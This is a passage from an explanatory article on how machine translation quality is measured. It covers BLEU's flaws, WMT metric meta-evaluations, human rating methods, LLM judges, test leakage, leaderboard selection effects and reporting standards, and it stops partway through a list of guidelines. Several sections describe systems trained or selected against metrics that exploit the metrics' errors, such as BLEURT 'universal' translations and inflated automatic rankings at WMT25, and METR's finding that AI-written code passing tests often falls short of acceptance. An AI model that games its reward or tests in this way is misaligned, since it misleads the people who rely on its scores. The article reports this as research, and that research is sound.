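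*Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) shows that if a translation is cut wherever two neighbouring words don't appear side by side in the reference, the pieces can be rearranged without lowering the BLEU score. The dangerous leaflet sentence has one such place, so "take this medicine with alcohol patients must" also scores 0.61. A translation with *k* words and *b* matching two-word runs splits into *k* − *b* pieces, which can be put in (*k* − *b*)! orders. One of the paper's examples has 18 words and ten matching runs, which gives eight pieces and 40,320 orders, including one that begins "which will he was". People would rate nearly all of these far below the original.

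Real systems can also differ in quality in ways that BLEU misses. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems by the US standards agency NIST, the entry that human judges ranked first came only sixth by BLEU. English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced it by choosing among machine-made alternatives and editing the result. The other six entries that Callison-Burch and his co-authors compared it with were all automatic systems of one type, and most of their developers had tuned them to raise BLEU. BLEU explained 87 percent of the variation in adequacy ratings among those six, but only 14 percent when the edited entry was included.

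BLEU worked well for comparing similar systems but badly for comparing different kinds of system. The three researchers recommended keeping it for tracking changes to one system and for comparing systems built in similar ways. Their recommendation is a sensibly scoped claim about a metric, with the same parts as a claim about a translation system.

### Comparing systems in pairs

WMT runs a meta-evaluation of metrics every year, at two levels. The system-level evaluation measures whether a metric ranks whole systems in the same order as human raters do, and the segment-level evaluation measures whether it gives a higher score to the better of two translations of the same passage. A metric can do well at the system level and badly at the segment level, because its errors on individual passages partly cancel out when the scores are averaged.

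For years WMT measured system-level agreement with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the metric's scores and the human scores lie on a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a few very bad systems can inflate it. Some invented numbers make the problem easy to see:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
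| A | 80 | 31 |
| B | 81 | 33 |
| C | 82 | 30 |
| D | 83 | 32 |
| E | 40 | 10 |

For the four good systems the correlation is exactly 0. Adding E raises it to 0.99, but the metric is still useless for choosing among the other four. When Mathur and colleagues removed such outliers from WMT's data, the correlations of BLEU and other metrics often dropped sharply. They also found that correlations become erratic in any small group of systems of similar quality, whether at the top or the bottom of the ranking. A low correlation among the best few systems may therefore be partly noise.

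*Pairwise accuracy* is harder to inflate. It's the share of system pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as the human raters do, and guessing gives 50 percent. In the invented example, the metric gets three of six pairs right without E and seven of ten with it, so the outlier still raises the score, but much less.

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) used this measure in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, a study of a company's decision whether to release a new version of its system. They compared 3,344 pairs of systems, drawn from 4,380 systems for which Microsoft had collected 2.3 million human ratings. COMET agreed with the human ratings on 83.4 percent of the pairs and BLEU on 74.6 percent. Both metrics did better when the study excluded the many pairs whose human ratings didn't differ significantly. The team concluded that relying on BLEU alone had held back progress, since developers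 who trusted it would have rejected some models that people preferred.

They recommended COMET as the main metric for such decisions, which was good advice in 2021. Four years later, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reported pairwise accuracy for WMT's new systems and languages. BLEU's was 76.7 percent, close to the old figure, while the 2022 version of COMET reached only 70.1 percent. The systems, the languages and the rating method had all changed, so it's hard to say how much each contributed to the difference from the earlier results. But anyone still using COMET because of the 2021 result would have been relying on evidence about a different population of systems.

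### Checking the human ratings

All these figures treat the human ratings as correct. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Experts, Errors, and Context* by having professional translators re-rate output from WMT's 2020 round with MQM. The translators saw whole documents, and fixed weights turned the errors they marked into a score:

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (output too garbled to mark error by error) | 25 |
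| Other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Other minor error | 1 |

A passage with one major mistranslation, two clumsy phrases and a misplaced comma gets 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1 points, and a lower total is better.

For English to German, the professionals ranked all three human translations above all seven machine translations. The human translations averaged between 0.75 and 1.41 points per segment, where lower is better, and the best machine translation averaged 2.02. WMT's own ratings had placed some machine translations above human ones. One of the human translations was a deliberate paraphrase that kept the meaning of an earlier translation but changed much of its wording. WMT's raters had placed it below most of the machine translations, and the professionals placed it third. For Chinese to English, the professionals also ranked the human translations first.

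Freitag and colleagues found that some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than WMT's crowd workers did. If the human ratings used in meta-evaluation are wrong, they lower a metric's score for correctly ranking the better translation higher and raise it for favouring literal translations as the raters do.

MQM is also open to question because its weights are a convention. A user who mainly wants to avoid disastrous mistakes might want a major error to count for more than five minor ones. But MQM ratings include the marked errors, so another translator can check whether those errors are real, which isn't possible with only a slider score.

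In ESA, which WMT25 used for 14 of its 16 language pairs, annotators still mark errors but choose the final score themselves. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) measured how well people agreed on those scores using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For nearly all language pairs and domains, alpha was below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing tentative conclusions. An average over hundreds of segments can still be reliable, but a single segment's score is much less so, and a metric that disagrees with it may not be wrong.

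### The leading metrics in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 WMT compared 48 automatic raters. For the system level it used soft pairwise accuracy, which takes account of how clear each difference is. If the human ratings show a decisive lead for one system and the metric shows a tie, the metric gets about half a mark for that pair. The segment-level measure is the share of comparisons in which the metric and the human agree that one translation is better, worse or tied. These are some of the averages that Lavie and colleagues report for the 14 language pairs that had references:

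| Automatic rater | How it works | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge that reasons first | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares meaning with the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Counts shared runs of letters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Counts shared runs of words | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Learned metric | 0.709 | 0.539 |
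| COMETKiwi-22 | Learned metric, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-cand | Reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Reads only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The last two are controls. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a text the same score, so its 0.509 is the result for a metric with no information about the systems. COMETKiwi-22, a leading metric of its kind three years earlier, scored 0.526. GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking whole systems, but it was no better at comparing individual translations than a program that didn't use the source text.

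LLM judges led at the system level, while old and simple metrics led at the segment level, which surprised the organisers. They suggest several possible causes, including harder texts, longer segments, a wider range of languages, and some developers tuning their translation systems to score well on COMET and related metrics. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems most likely to have been tuned in this way, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, which brought it level with BLEU, whose score hardly changed.

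A metric that compares output with a reference also depends on how good the reference is. Lavie and colleagues separated the languages where human raters had ranked the reference translation at the top from those where they had ranked it fairly low. In the second group, agreement with the raters was 0.15 lower for BLEU but only 0.03 lower for GPT-4.1, which didn't use the reference.

The most worrying failures involved translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100. Many of these were in the wrong dialect or script, like the Egyptian Arabic news that came out in Modern Standard Arabic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each program detected them, using F1, a score that combines the share of bad translations caught with the share of alarms that were correct. For Bhojpuri, a second human annotator scored 78 percent and the best program 67. For Serbian, the figures were 86 and 74.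 For Egyptian Arabic, the annotator scored 98 percent and the best programs 84, but Sentinel-src scored 76 without using the translations at all. So many of the Egyptian Arabic translations were bad that a program could get that score by flagging every one.

Telling the judge what to look for doesn't necessarily solve this. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* reports that LLMs gave credit to accurate translations in the wrong language variety even though the prompt told them to score these as zero. But for Icelandic and Russian, some programs matched or beat the second annotator at finding the worst translations, which may reflect how hard it is to get two people to agree as much as how well the programs did.

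By 2026 the LLM judges had moved ahead at both levels. *Hy-MT3* reproduces WMT's official results for eight language pairs. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, scored 0.924 at the system level and 0.736 at the segment level. chrF scored 0.890 and 0.601, and COMET-22 scored 0.862 and 0.610. LLM judges have certainly improved, but the gap between 0.489 and 0.736 does not measure by how much, because the test also changed. WMT's segment-level measure now tests whether the size of a difference matches as well as its direction. According to WMT26 (2026), some of the languages were also new, and annotators now rated three translations at once. The 2026 scores can be fairly compared with each other, and they show the LLMs clearly ahead on individual segments but only slightly ahead on whole systems.

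Automatic raters were weak at marking exact errors in 2025, but *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes an LLM-based evaluator called ORBIT that finds error spans about as well as expert annotators do, for roughly a twentieth of the cost. The new expert ratings behind this result were for English to Russian, a pair with plenty of text to learn from, so they don't show whether ORBIT would do as well on Bhojpuri.

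An automatic metric can give consistent scores without being accurate. Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten annotators and its own LLM judge, TransRubric, score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. The annotators' scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric. But this compares ten different people with one program run ten times, and a person who rated the same translation ten times would probably be fairly consistent too. A more informative test checked which of two translations each rater preferred. TransRubric agreed with the experts' final verdict 59.9 percent of the time, while the annotators averaged 54.7 percent. The experts had built that verdict from the annotators' own scores, which if anything helped the annotators. By this test, TransRubric is a better rater than most of the ten annotators,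 though it still disagrees with the experts on about 40 percent of comparisons.

### Rankings and absolute claims

Validating a metric for ranking weak systems does not validate it for ranking strong ones, or for judging whether any system is good. Weak systems make large, frequent errors that almost any metric can detect. Strong systems differ in tone, consistency and the occasional serious mistake, and a metric may miss these differences. Its published correlation with human ratings then appears to support uses that researchers never tested.

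Lavie and colleagues worked out how large a difference between two systems' metric scores has to be before there is an 80 percent chance that people would see a significant difference in the same direction. For BLEU, on its 100-point scale, the threshold was 3.0 points, but a lead of only 0.87 points was usually enough to pass a significance test on the BLEU scores themselves. So a developer with a lead of 1.5 points can truthfully report a statistically significant improvement that human raters might well not notice. The thresholds come from pooling 14 language pairs, and the organisers warn against using them in place of human ratings.

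An absolute claim needs a cut-off as well as a ranking. In 2026 WMT added a task in which programs had to decide whether a passage was free of errors and could be released without a human checking it. A program that ranks every passage perfectly can still fail this task if its cut-off is wrong. Garland and Berger (2026) describe this difficulty as entrants in *Pterodactyl*. They developed their program on older ratings, counting a passage as error-free if it scored at least 85 and had no marked errors, but nobody yet knew whether annotators using the new method would be stricter. They therefore chose a prompt whose results changed little when the cut-off moved, and accepted slightly worse results at the best cut-off.

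### Using a metric to save human ratings

Developers still can't afford to have people rate everything. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, offer a way to use a biased metric without inheriting its bias. People rate a random sample of texts, and the metric scores those and many more. The estimate of how far system A is ahead of system B is then:

(the metric's average lead for A on the unrated texts) + (the human lead minus the metric's lead, averaged over the rated texts)

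Say a metric puts A ahead by 5 points on 10,000 unrated texts. On 200 rated texts it puts A ahead by 4 points, but people put A ahead by only 1. The metric exaggerates A's lead by 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 5 − 3 = 2. The full method also multiplies the metric's scores by a weight, which is close to zero if those scores are unrelated to the human ratings. The estimate then uses the human ratings alone.

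When unrated texts greatly outnumber rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is about *r*², where *r* is the correlation across texts between the metric's differences and the human differences. A correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the ratings, and 0.7 saves about half. This use of a metric is more modest than replacing the raters and much easier to defend. It requires the rated texts to be a random sample of the same material as the unrated ones, so a correction worked out on news won't fix the scores for discharge letters. If the human raters are mistaken, the method reproduces their mistakes.

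### Code that passes its tests

In programming, the usual automatic metric is a set of tests that run the code and check what it does. Tests look more objective than BLEU, since code either passes or fails. In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared such tests with human review in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests on 38 percent of them. METR's staff reviewed a sample of the work by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. Even the code that passed had problems such as missing documentation, too few new tests and poor formatting. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix the code that passed, about a third of the time it took people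 to do such a task from scratch.

The agent had therefore done useful work, but the claim that it "solves 38 percent of real programming tasks" would have been wrong if solving a task means finishing it. The study covered only 18 tasks and one model, so it couldn't show how common the problem was.

The follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used the right judges, the software's own maintainers. It examined fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark in which AI systems fix reported faults in open-source software and are scored by tests. METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written fixes, along with 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human-written fixes, so reviewers are evidently strict or inconsistent. Without this comparison,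 METR would have attributed every rejection to flaws in the AI fixes. After adjusting for it, METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

The AI systems had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human contributor would, and the models dated from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may well write code that maintainers like better. But a higher score on the same tests can't show that, because the tests didn't measure what the maintainers objected to. A developer who wants to claim that a model's fixes are ready to use could have maintainers review a random sample of those that pass, mixed with human fixes and without labels, and multiply the pass rate by the share of the model's fixes they accept.

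## Finding out whether the score has been gamed

A metric can agree well with human raters and then stop agreeing once developers use it to improve their systems. Metric gaming means raising a score by exploiting the metric's errors rather than by improving what the metric is meant to measure. This can happen without cheating, because a developer who keeps whichever outputs score highest will keep some that are better and some that the metric overrates.

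### How much of the gain is real

Suppose a system produces 64 candidate translations of a sentence and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the translation's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and both are measured in standard deviations of quality.

1. The variances add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 units.
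2. The highest of 64 normally distributed values is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore expected to be 2.34 × 1.41 = 3.3 units above average.
3. Quality makes up half the variance of the scores, so it accounts for half of the winner's expected lead. The true gain is about 1.7 units, and the rest is error.

In general, the real share of the gain is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the scores. Adding candidates doesn't change that share here, but it does increase the amount of error:

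| Candidates | Measured gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

So selection does make the translations better, but using the same metric to compare this system with another can rank them wrongly. Suppose a rival's ordinary translations are 2 units above the first system's average, and its developer doesn't select by metric. The metric then puts the rival 1.3 units behind when it is really 0.3 ahead.

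The metric also becomes less informative about the translations it is used to select. Across all candidates, its correlation with quality is 0.71. Across the top-scoring translations of many sentences, one per sentence, the correlation is only about 0.4, because their scores are all high and much of the remaining difference between those scores is error. Real metrics can do worse, since their errors may be much larger on strange outputs than on ordinary ones.

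### Choosing among candidates

One common way to choose is minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system samples many translations, and a metric measures how similar each candidate is to the others, which stand in for a reference. The formula is:

chosen translation = the *h* in *C* with the highest value of (1/|*S*|) × Σ *u*(*h*, *s*)

Here *C* is the set of candidates, *S* is the set of stand-in references, *u* is the metric, and the sum runs over every *s* in *S*. The "risk" is the expected loss from choosing a translation unlike the true one. Picking the candidate with the highest average similarity to the stand-in references keeps that risk low.

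Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this method to look for a metric's blind spots. They sampled 100 translations for each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction between English and German, and used the same 100 as both candidates and stand-ins for reference translations. When they used COMET to choose among the candidates, the chosen translation could contain a wrong number, such as 1980 instead of 1970 for the year a member left a band, even in cases where most of the samples had the right number.

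They then checked the numbers systematically and found that 4.4 percent were wrong with BLEU as the metric, 7.2 percent with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6 percent with a 2021 version trained on MQM ratings. People's names were also wrong more often with COMET, most clearly in translation into German.

In an earlier WMT test that changed one thing at a time, COMET had mostly scored a correct human translation above a copy with the numbers swapped. Among 100 imperfect candidates, however, a translation with the wrong year can outscore one with the right year by being smoother elsewhere, and COMET took off too little for the wrong year. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on artificial errors, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Ordinary decoding, which looks for the translation the system itself gives the highest probability, got more numbers right than any of these methods.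 A metric's failure to penalize an error enough may therefore do little harm until someone uses the metric to select translations.

*Reranking* is a simpler method, in which a program estimates the quality of each candidate from the source text, without a reference, and the developer keeps the best. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested how well programs do this for translation from English into Chinese and Russian. For each of about 200 texts per language pair, they took eight translations that people had rated at WMT25 and had each program pick one. Guessing would pick the translation people rated highest about 12.5 percent of the time. Learned metrics picked it 14 to 18 percent of the time for Chinese and 11 to 18 percent for Russian. Gemini 3.5 Flash, used as an LLM judge, picked it 20 percent of the time for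 Chinese and 36 percent for Russian.

Some of those WMT25 systems had already been tuned with learned metrics, which could explain why such metrics barely separated them. The translations may also have been close in quality. Either way, the judge was clearly better than the metrics, and Wu and colleagues used it for their own entry. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote a series of candidate translations, and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose among them. This is a sensible way to build a translator, but a high score from a Gemini judge would be poor evidence that the method worked.

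### Training with the metric as reward

Developers can also use a metric during training, so that the system learns to produce high-scoring translations in the first place. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe how Tencent did this for a model with seven billion parameters. The reward for a translation was:

reward = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3

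The model wrote a group of translations for each source text. The training program subtracted the group's average reward from each translation's reward and divided the difference by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusted the model to make translations with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

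If all the translations in a group are equally good, their rewards still differ a little because of errors in the metrics. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies these differences, so training pushes the model towards the highest-scoring translation as strongly as if that translation were really better.

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) tested metrics by training translation systems to maximise them. With BLEURT, a learned metric, this produced "universal" translations that scored well whatever the source text was. The researchers traced the weakness partly to biases in the metric's training data, and reduced it by adding a check on individual words.

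Tencent's developers ran into a milder version of this problem. Their *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) says that models tended to repeat themselves late in training, so the team added a repetition penalty. They also added a reward for correct terminology because XCOMET might miss it. Patches like these fix the errors that developers notice, but training can still exploit the others.

### Why a second metric may not help

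*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) found that training with one metric and testing with another often isn't enough to prevent a gamed score. It defines *metric interference* as the use of the same metric, or a related one, in both development and evaluation. Interference distorted the scores of individual translations even when nobody had optimised the evaluation metric directly. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) similarly found that learned metrics overrated translations chosen with other learned metrics, compared with human ratings. This may be because the metrics learned from similar human ratings and so make similar mistakes.

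Interference can start before a metric is used for reward or reranking. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* also found it when developers used metrics to filter training data, which is routine. Tencent's team filtered data with CometKiwi, a learned metric that needs no reference translation. In 2025, WMT's organisers supplied CometKiwi scores for most of the training data they recommended, then used a larger version of CometKiwi in their automatic ranking. Entrants could therefore have unintentionally tuned their systems towards part of the test.

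### Automatic and human rankings at WMT25

The preliminary automatic ranking at WMT25 combined CometKiwi with two other learned metrics, XCOMET and MetricX, and two LLM judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Its training reward included a larger version of XCOMET and an LLM judge with a prompt similar to WMT's.

Human raters then scored the systems for 16 of the pairs. These are some of their averages out of 100, as Kocmi and colleagues report them:

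| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best other machine | Human translation | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place among machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 82.1 | 2nd |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 84.5 | 2nd |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 70.5 | 2nd |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 | 4th |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 83.1 | 5th |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 89.2 | 7th |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 78.5 | Joint 12th |

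In the 15 human-rated pairs where the automatic ranking had put it first, it typically placed fourth among the machines. It was in the top five for 13 of them, and for Korean it had the best score of any machine, though not by a significant margin. It also outscored the human translation in seven pairs. This is an excellent result for a model small enough to run on a single good graphics card, and in ten pairs it was the best entry in WMT's category for small open models. But it was not the best translation system in the world, although the automatic ranking had suggested it was.

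Some drop was to be expected, because the system that comes first in a noisy ranking has probably been lucky and will tend to do worse when measured again. But luck would have put different systems first for different languages. The same system came first for almost all of them, so the errors must have favoured it consistently.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that using metrics as a reward may explain the drop. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking. Their explanation is the most likely one for the general pattern, though the evidence is indirect. A direct test would be to have people rate translations the model produced before and after the reward training. If the metrics rose much more than the human ratings, the difference would show how much of the metric gain was error. Zheng and colleagues report only automatic scores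 for their system.

They also describe Shy-hunyuan-MT as ranking first in all 31 directions (counting Serbian once for each script), but their table ranks it 11.5 for Bhojpuri. The table lists its score there as 40.6 on chrF++, a metric that counts shared runs of letters and words. In the organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, 40.6 is Gemini's score, and Shy-hunyuan-MT has 28.8. Human raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT's Bhojpuri translations 1.7 out of 100.

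*Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* correctly states that the models ranked first in 30 of 31 language pairs at WMT25, but doesn't say that this was the automatic ranking. The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models* repeated the figure with the same omission. Tencent couldn't have cited the human results, which came out in November, two months after the technical report. But it could have said that the ranking was automatic, and the organisers had already warned that this ranking might be biased towards systems that rerank their output with metrics.

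### What went wrong in Egyptian Arabic

Nine of the 18 machine systems that people rated for Egyptian Arabic scored below 4 out of 100, and the other nine scored at least 29. The system that came first with the metrics was in the low group, at 3.2. On its own, that result looks like an extreme case of gaming, but reward training for one system can't explain the gap between the two groups.

Many of these systems probably wrote Modern Standard Arabic, as Gemini seems to have done for the news texts. Kocmi and colleagues point out that metrics which estimate quality without a reference would probably miss this, because such metrics usually have no information about which language or variety the user asked for. The scores of individual metrics support this explanation:

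| System | Human raters | CometKiwi | XCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 0.534 | 0.265 | 84.1 |
| Command A | 74.0 | 0.533 | 0.238 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | 0.552 | 0.267 | 84.5 |
| CommandA-WMT | 34.6 | 0.621 | 0.311 | 75.4 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 3.2 | 0.658 | 0.388 | 75.0 |
| SRPOL | 0.9 | 0.641 | 0.286 | 61.7 |

CometKiwi gave each of the nine systems that human raters scored below 4 a higher score than any of the six they scored above 50. The nine include general-purpose models and an online service whose translations the organisers had collected themselves, so it's unlikely that all nine had been tuned to game WMT's metrics. GPT-4.1's scores as a judge were closer to the human ratings, perhaps because its prompt named the target language, but it still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.

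The metrics' insensitivity to dialect may explain most of the gap between automatic and human scores, but gaming could have widened it. If a reward scores formal Arabic higher than Egyptian, training will push a model towards formal Arabic. The two versions of Command A may be an example. In Egyptian Arabic, the version entered for WMT ranked much higher than the ordinary one on automatic metrics, but people scored it less than half as high. In Czech, the WMT version did better with both the metrics and people, so preparing for the competition wasn't harmful in itself.

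An Egyptian reader could settle the first question in an afternoon by marking which variety of Arabic each system used. Someone would have to do the same for Tencent's model before and after the reward training to find out whether the reward was responsible. If the model was already writing formal Arabic before that training, the reward only failed to correct this.

### Leaked test texts

Test-set leakage is a different problem, in which a model learns from the texts, or even the reference translations, that testers later use to score it. The model can then repeat answers it has seen, so the score overstates how well it handles new texts.

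Testing on new texts prevents leakage but not metric gaming, because a metric makes the same kinds of error on new material. A developer therefore can't answer a charge of metric gaming by pointing out that the test was new. WMT's organisers gathered most of the English texts for 2025 that spring and commissioned new translations of all of them, so leakage is unlikely to explain Shy-hunyuan-MT's first places.

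FLORES is much more exposed to contamination because its sentences and translations have been public for years. In *From LLM to NMT*, Enis and Hopkins (2024) found signs that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had been trained on FLORES-200. They built new tests, which confirmed that the model was good at translating less common languages into English, so the claim was largely right even though the contaminated score was bad evidence for it.

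Kocyigit and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, deliberately added test examples to the training data of models with one billion and eight billion parameters. When the examples included both the source and its translation, BLEU rose by up to 30 points for the larger model. The larger model's scores were inflated 2.5 times as much as the smaller model's, so leakage can also exaggerate the benefit of making models bigger.

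Training data can overlap with a benchmark without including the test answers. Tencent's team trained a model on the FLORES-200 development set and reported its results on FLORES-200. Developers are free to use the development set, and the test set is separate, so this doesn't show that the model had seen the answers. But the two sets have the same kind of sentences, translated under the same instructions, so training on one probably helps with the other. A good FLORES score for this model is weaker evidence that it translates everyday text well than the same score for a model that never trained on FLORES.

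A drop from an old test to a new one doesn't prove leakage either, because the new texts may be harder. *North Small Translate*, for instance, calls an extended version of WMT's 2024 test significantly easier than the 2026 test. For comparison, a tester can include a model whose training ended before the old test came out. If that model drops by 5 points and a newer one by 15, the extra 10 points are a reason to suspect leakage. They could also reflect other differences between the models, so the tester should look for direct evidence too, such as a model completing test sentences word for word from their openings.

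### The Leaderboard Illusion

Human votes can also be gamed by selection. On the public website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer, and the operators turn the votes into a ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised the operators for letting some companies test several private versions of a model before choosing which to release. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

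By the earlier arithmetic, if 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, even if every voter is honest. Singh and colleagues also objected that the big companies received far more of the site's data than others did. When the researchers trained a model on such data, its win rate on a related test more than doubled.

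The site's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its simulation of the effect was flawed. They argued that versions of a model differ in quality, so the best score may belong to the best version. They compared the criticism to calling it unfair that the best shooter in basketball has the highest shooting percentage. They also said that any provider could test privately, and that they published a score only for the version a company released. They pointed out that the training experiment used an LLM judge instead of their human voters.

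The operators are right that picking the best of several versions is a normal part of development, and new votes on the released version will gradually remove the part of its score that came from luck. They won't remove the part that came from fitting the tastes of the site's users. In April 2025 Meta publicised the high ranking of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. It released a different version to the public, which ranked far lower when the operators added it.

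### Checks for gaming

The most useful check is to have people rate the systems that the metric ranks highest, since those are the most likely to have benefited from its errors. But rating only those systems excludes any good system with low automatic scores. WMT had this problem in 2025, when it used its automatic ranking to decide which systems people would rate. For 2026 it planned to have people rate every entry except obviously broken ones. According to Kanojia and colleagues, the human evaluation covered 48 systems and produced about 102,000 ratings.

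If that's too expensive, a developer can vary the amount of selection and have people rate a sample at each level. In the example with 64 candidates, going from 8 to 64 raised the measured gain by 1.3 units and the true gain by 0.7. Plotting the human ratings next to the metric's scores makes a gap like that easy to see and shows when further selection is no longer worthwhile.

A tester should also use a metric that the developers did not use at any stage, including data filtering, and that works differently from the ones they did use. Testing a model trained with XCOMET on another COMET metric is a weak check. LLM judges are more independent of learned metrics for now, but developers already use them as rewards and rerankers. The verification rules that Zouhar and colleagues collected for the Last Translation Benchmark are another option, although developers could train on those too once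 they are public.

The tester also needs fresh texts, to rule out leakage. Beyond that, the tester depends on the developer to disclose which metrics, judges and test sets the team used, what it used them for, and how many versions it tried before choosing one. In 2026, WMT required entrants to complete a questionnaire about each system. People outside Tencent could connect its model's automatic scores with the way it was trained only because the team had published its reward formula.

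## Reporting results so that others can check the scope

Readers can check a claim only against the details its authors publish. For years, most translation researchers published BLEU scores without saying exactly how they had prepared the text, so readers couldn't tell whether scores from two papers were comparable.

### SacreBLEU and its signature

BLEU counts matching runs of words, so a score depends on how the scoring program splits text into words and whether it ignores capital letters. For example, it may count "rich-text" as one word or two. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) took one online service's translations for 12 language pairs at WMT 2017 and scored them after preparing the text in several common ways. Within a language pair, scores for the same translations typically differed by about 1 point. For German to English they ranged from 31.2 to 33.0, a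 bigger gap than many papers report as an improvement.

Scores also depended on the number of reference translations and the version of the test set. The same service's English-to-Finnish output scored 22.04 against one reference translation and 25.25 against two. WMT's 2014 English-to-German test exists in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and many researchers didn't say which they had used. Post looked up how seven influential papers had calculated BLEU, and the answer was unclear for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

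Post's solution was a free program called SacreBLEU. It downloads the reference translations itself, so users can't alter them, and it always splits the text into words in the same documented way. It also prints a signature that records the settings. One of Post's examples has these fields:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c.mixed | Capital letters count |
| l.en-de | English to German |
| #.1 | One reference translation |
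| s.exp | Exponential smoothing, which deals with run lengths that have no matches |
| t.wmt14 | WMT's 2014 test set |
| tok.13a | WMT's standard way of splitting text into words |
| v.1.2.10 | The version of SacreBLEU |

Readers can compare two BLEU scores that have the same SacreBLEU signature. *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls SacreBLEU the gold standard for published BLEU scores. But the signature records only the measure and the test set, not how the developers trained the system or how many versions they tried. Even when BLEU scores are reproducible, the worse translation can get the higher score.

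### The audit of 769 papers

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers that compared translation systems at the main computational linguistics conferences from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 98.8 percent reported BLEU, and 74.3 percent used no other metric and no human ratings. That share was 82.1 percent in 2019 and 2020. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics during the decade, but 89 percent of them never appeared in a translation paper at these conferences other than the one that introduced them.

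Significance testing was most common in 2011, when 65 percent of papers used it, and it declined sharply after 2016. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 percent of papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, and 38.5 percent argued that a method was better based on comparisons between systems that used different data. In those two years, 38 papers (17.4 percent) relied on BLEU alone, copied scores, used neither SacreBLEU nor a significance test, and compared systems that used different data.

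These shortcuts can easily produce a false improvement. Preparing the text differently raised the BLEU score of one Chinese-to-English system from 36.6 to 39.5. Researchers also routinely drop long sentences from the training data and rarely mention it. When Marie and colleagues lowered the maximum length from 120 units to 60, their English-to-German system's score fell from 30.9 to 26.6. Researchers who introduced a new method and also changed the length limit could credit the method with a gain that came from the limit.

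They proposed a four-point guideline and gave each paper one point for each item it followed:

1. Don't rely on BLEU alone. Add or substitute a metric that agrees better with people, or human ratings.
2. Test whether differences in score are statistically significant.
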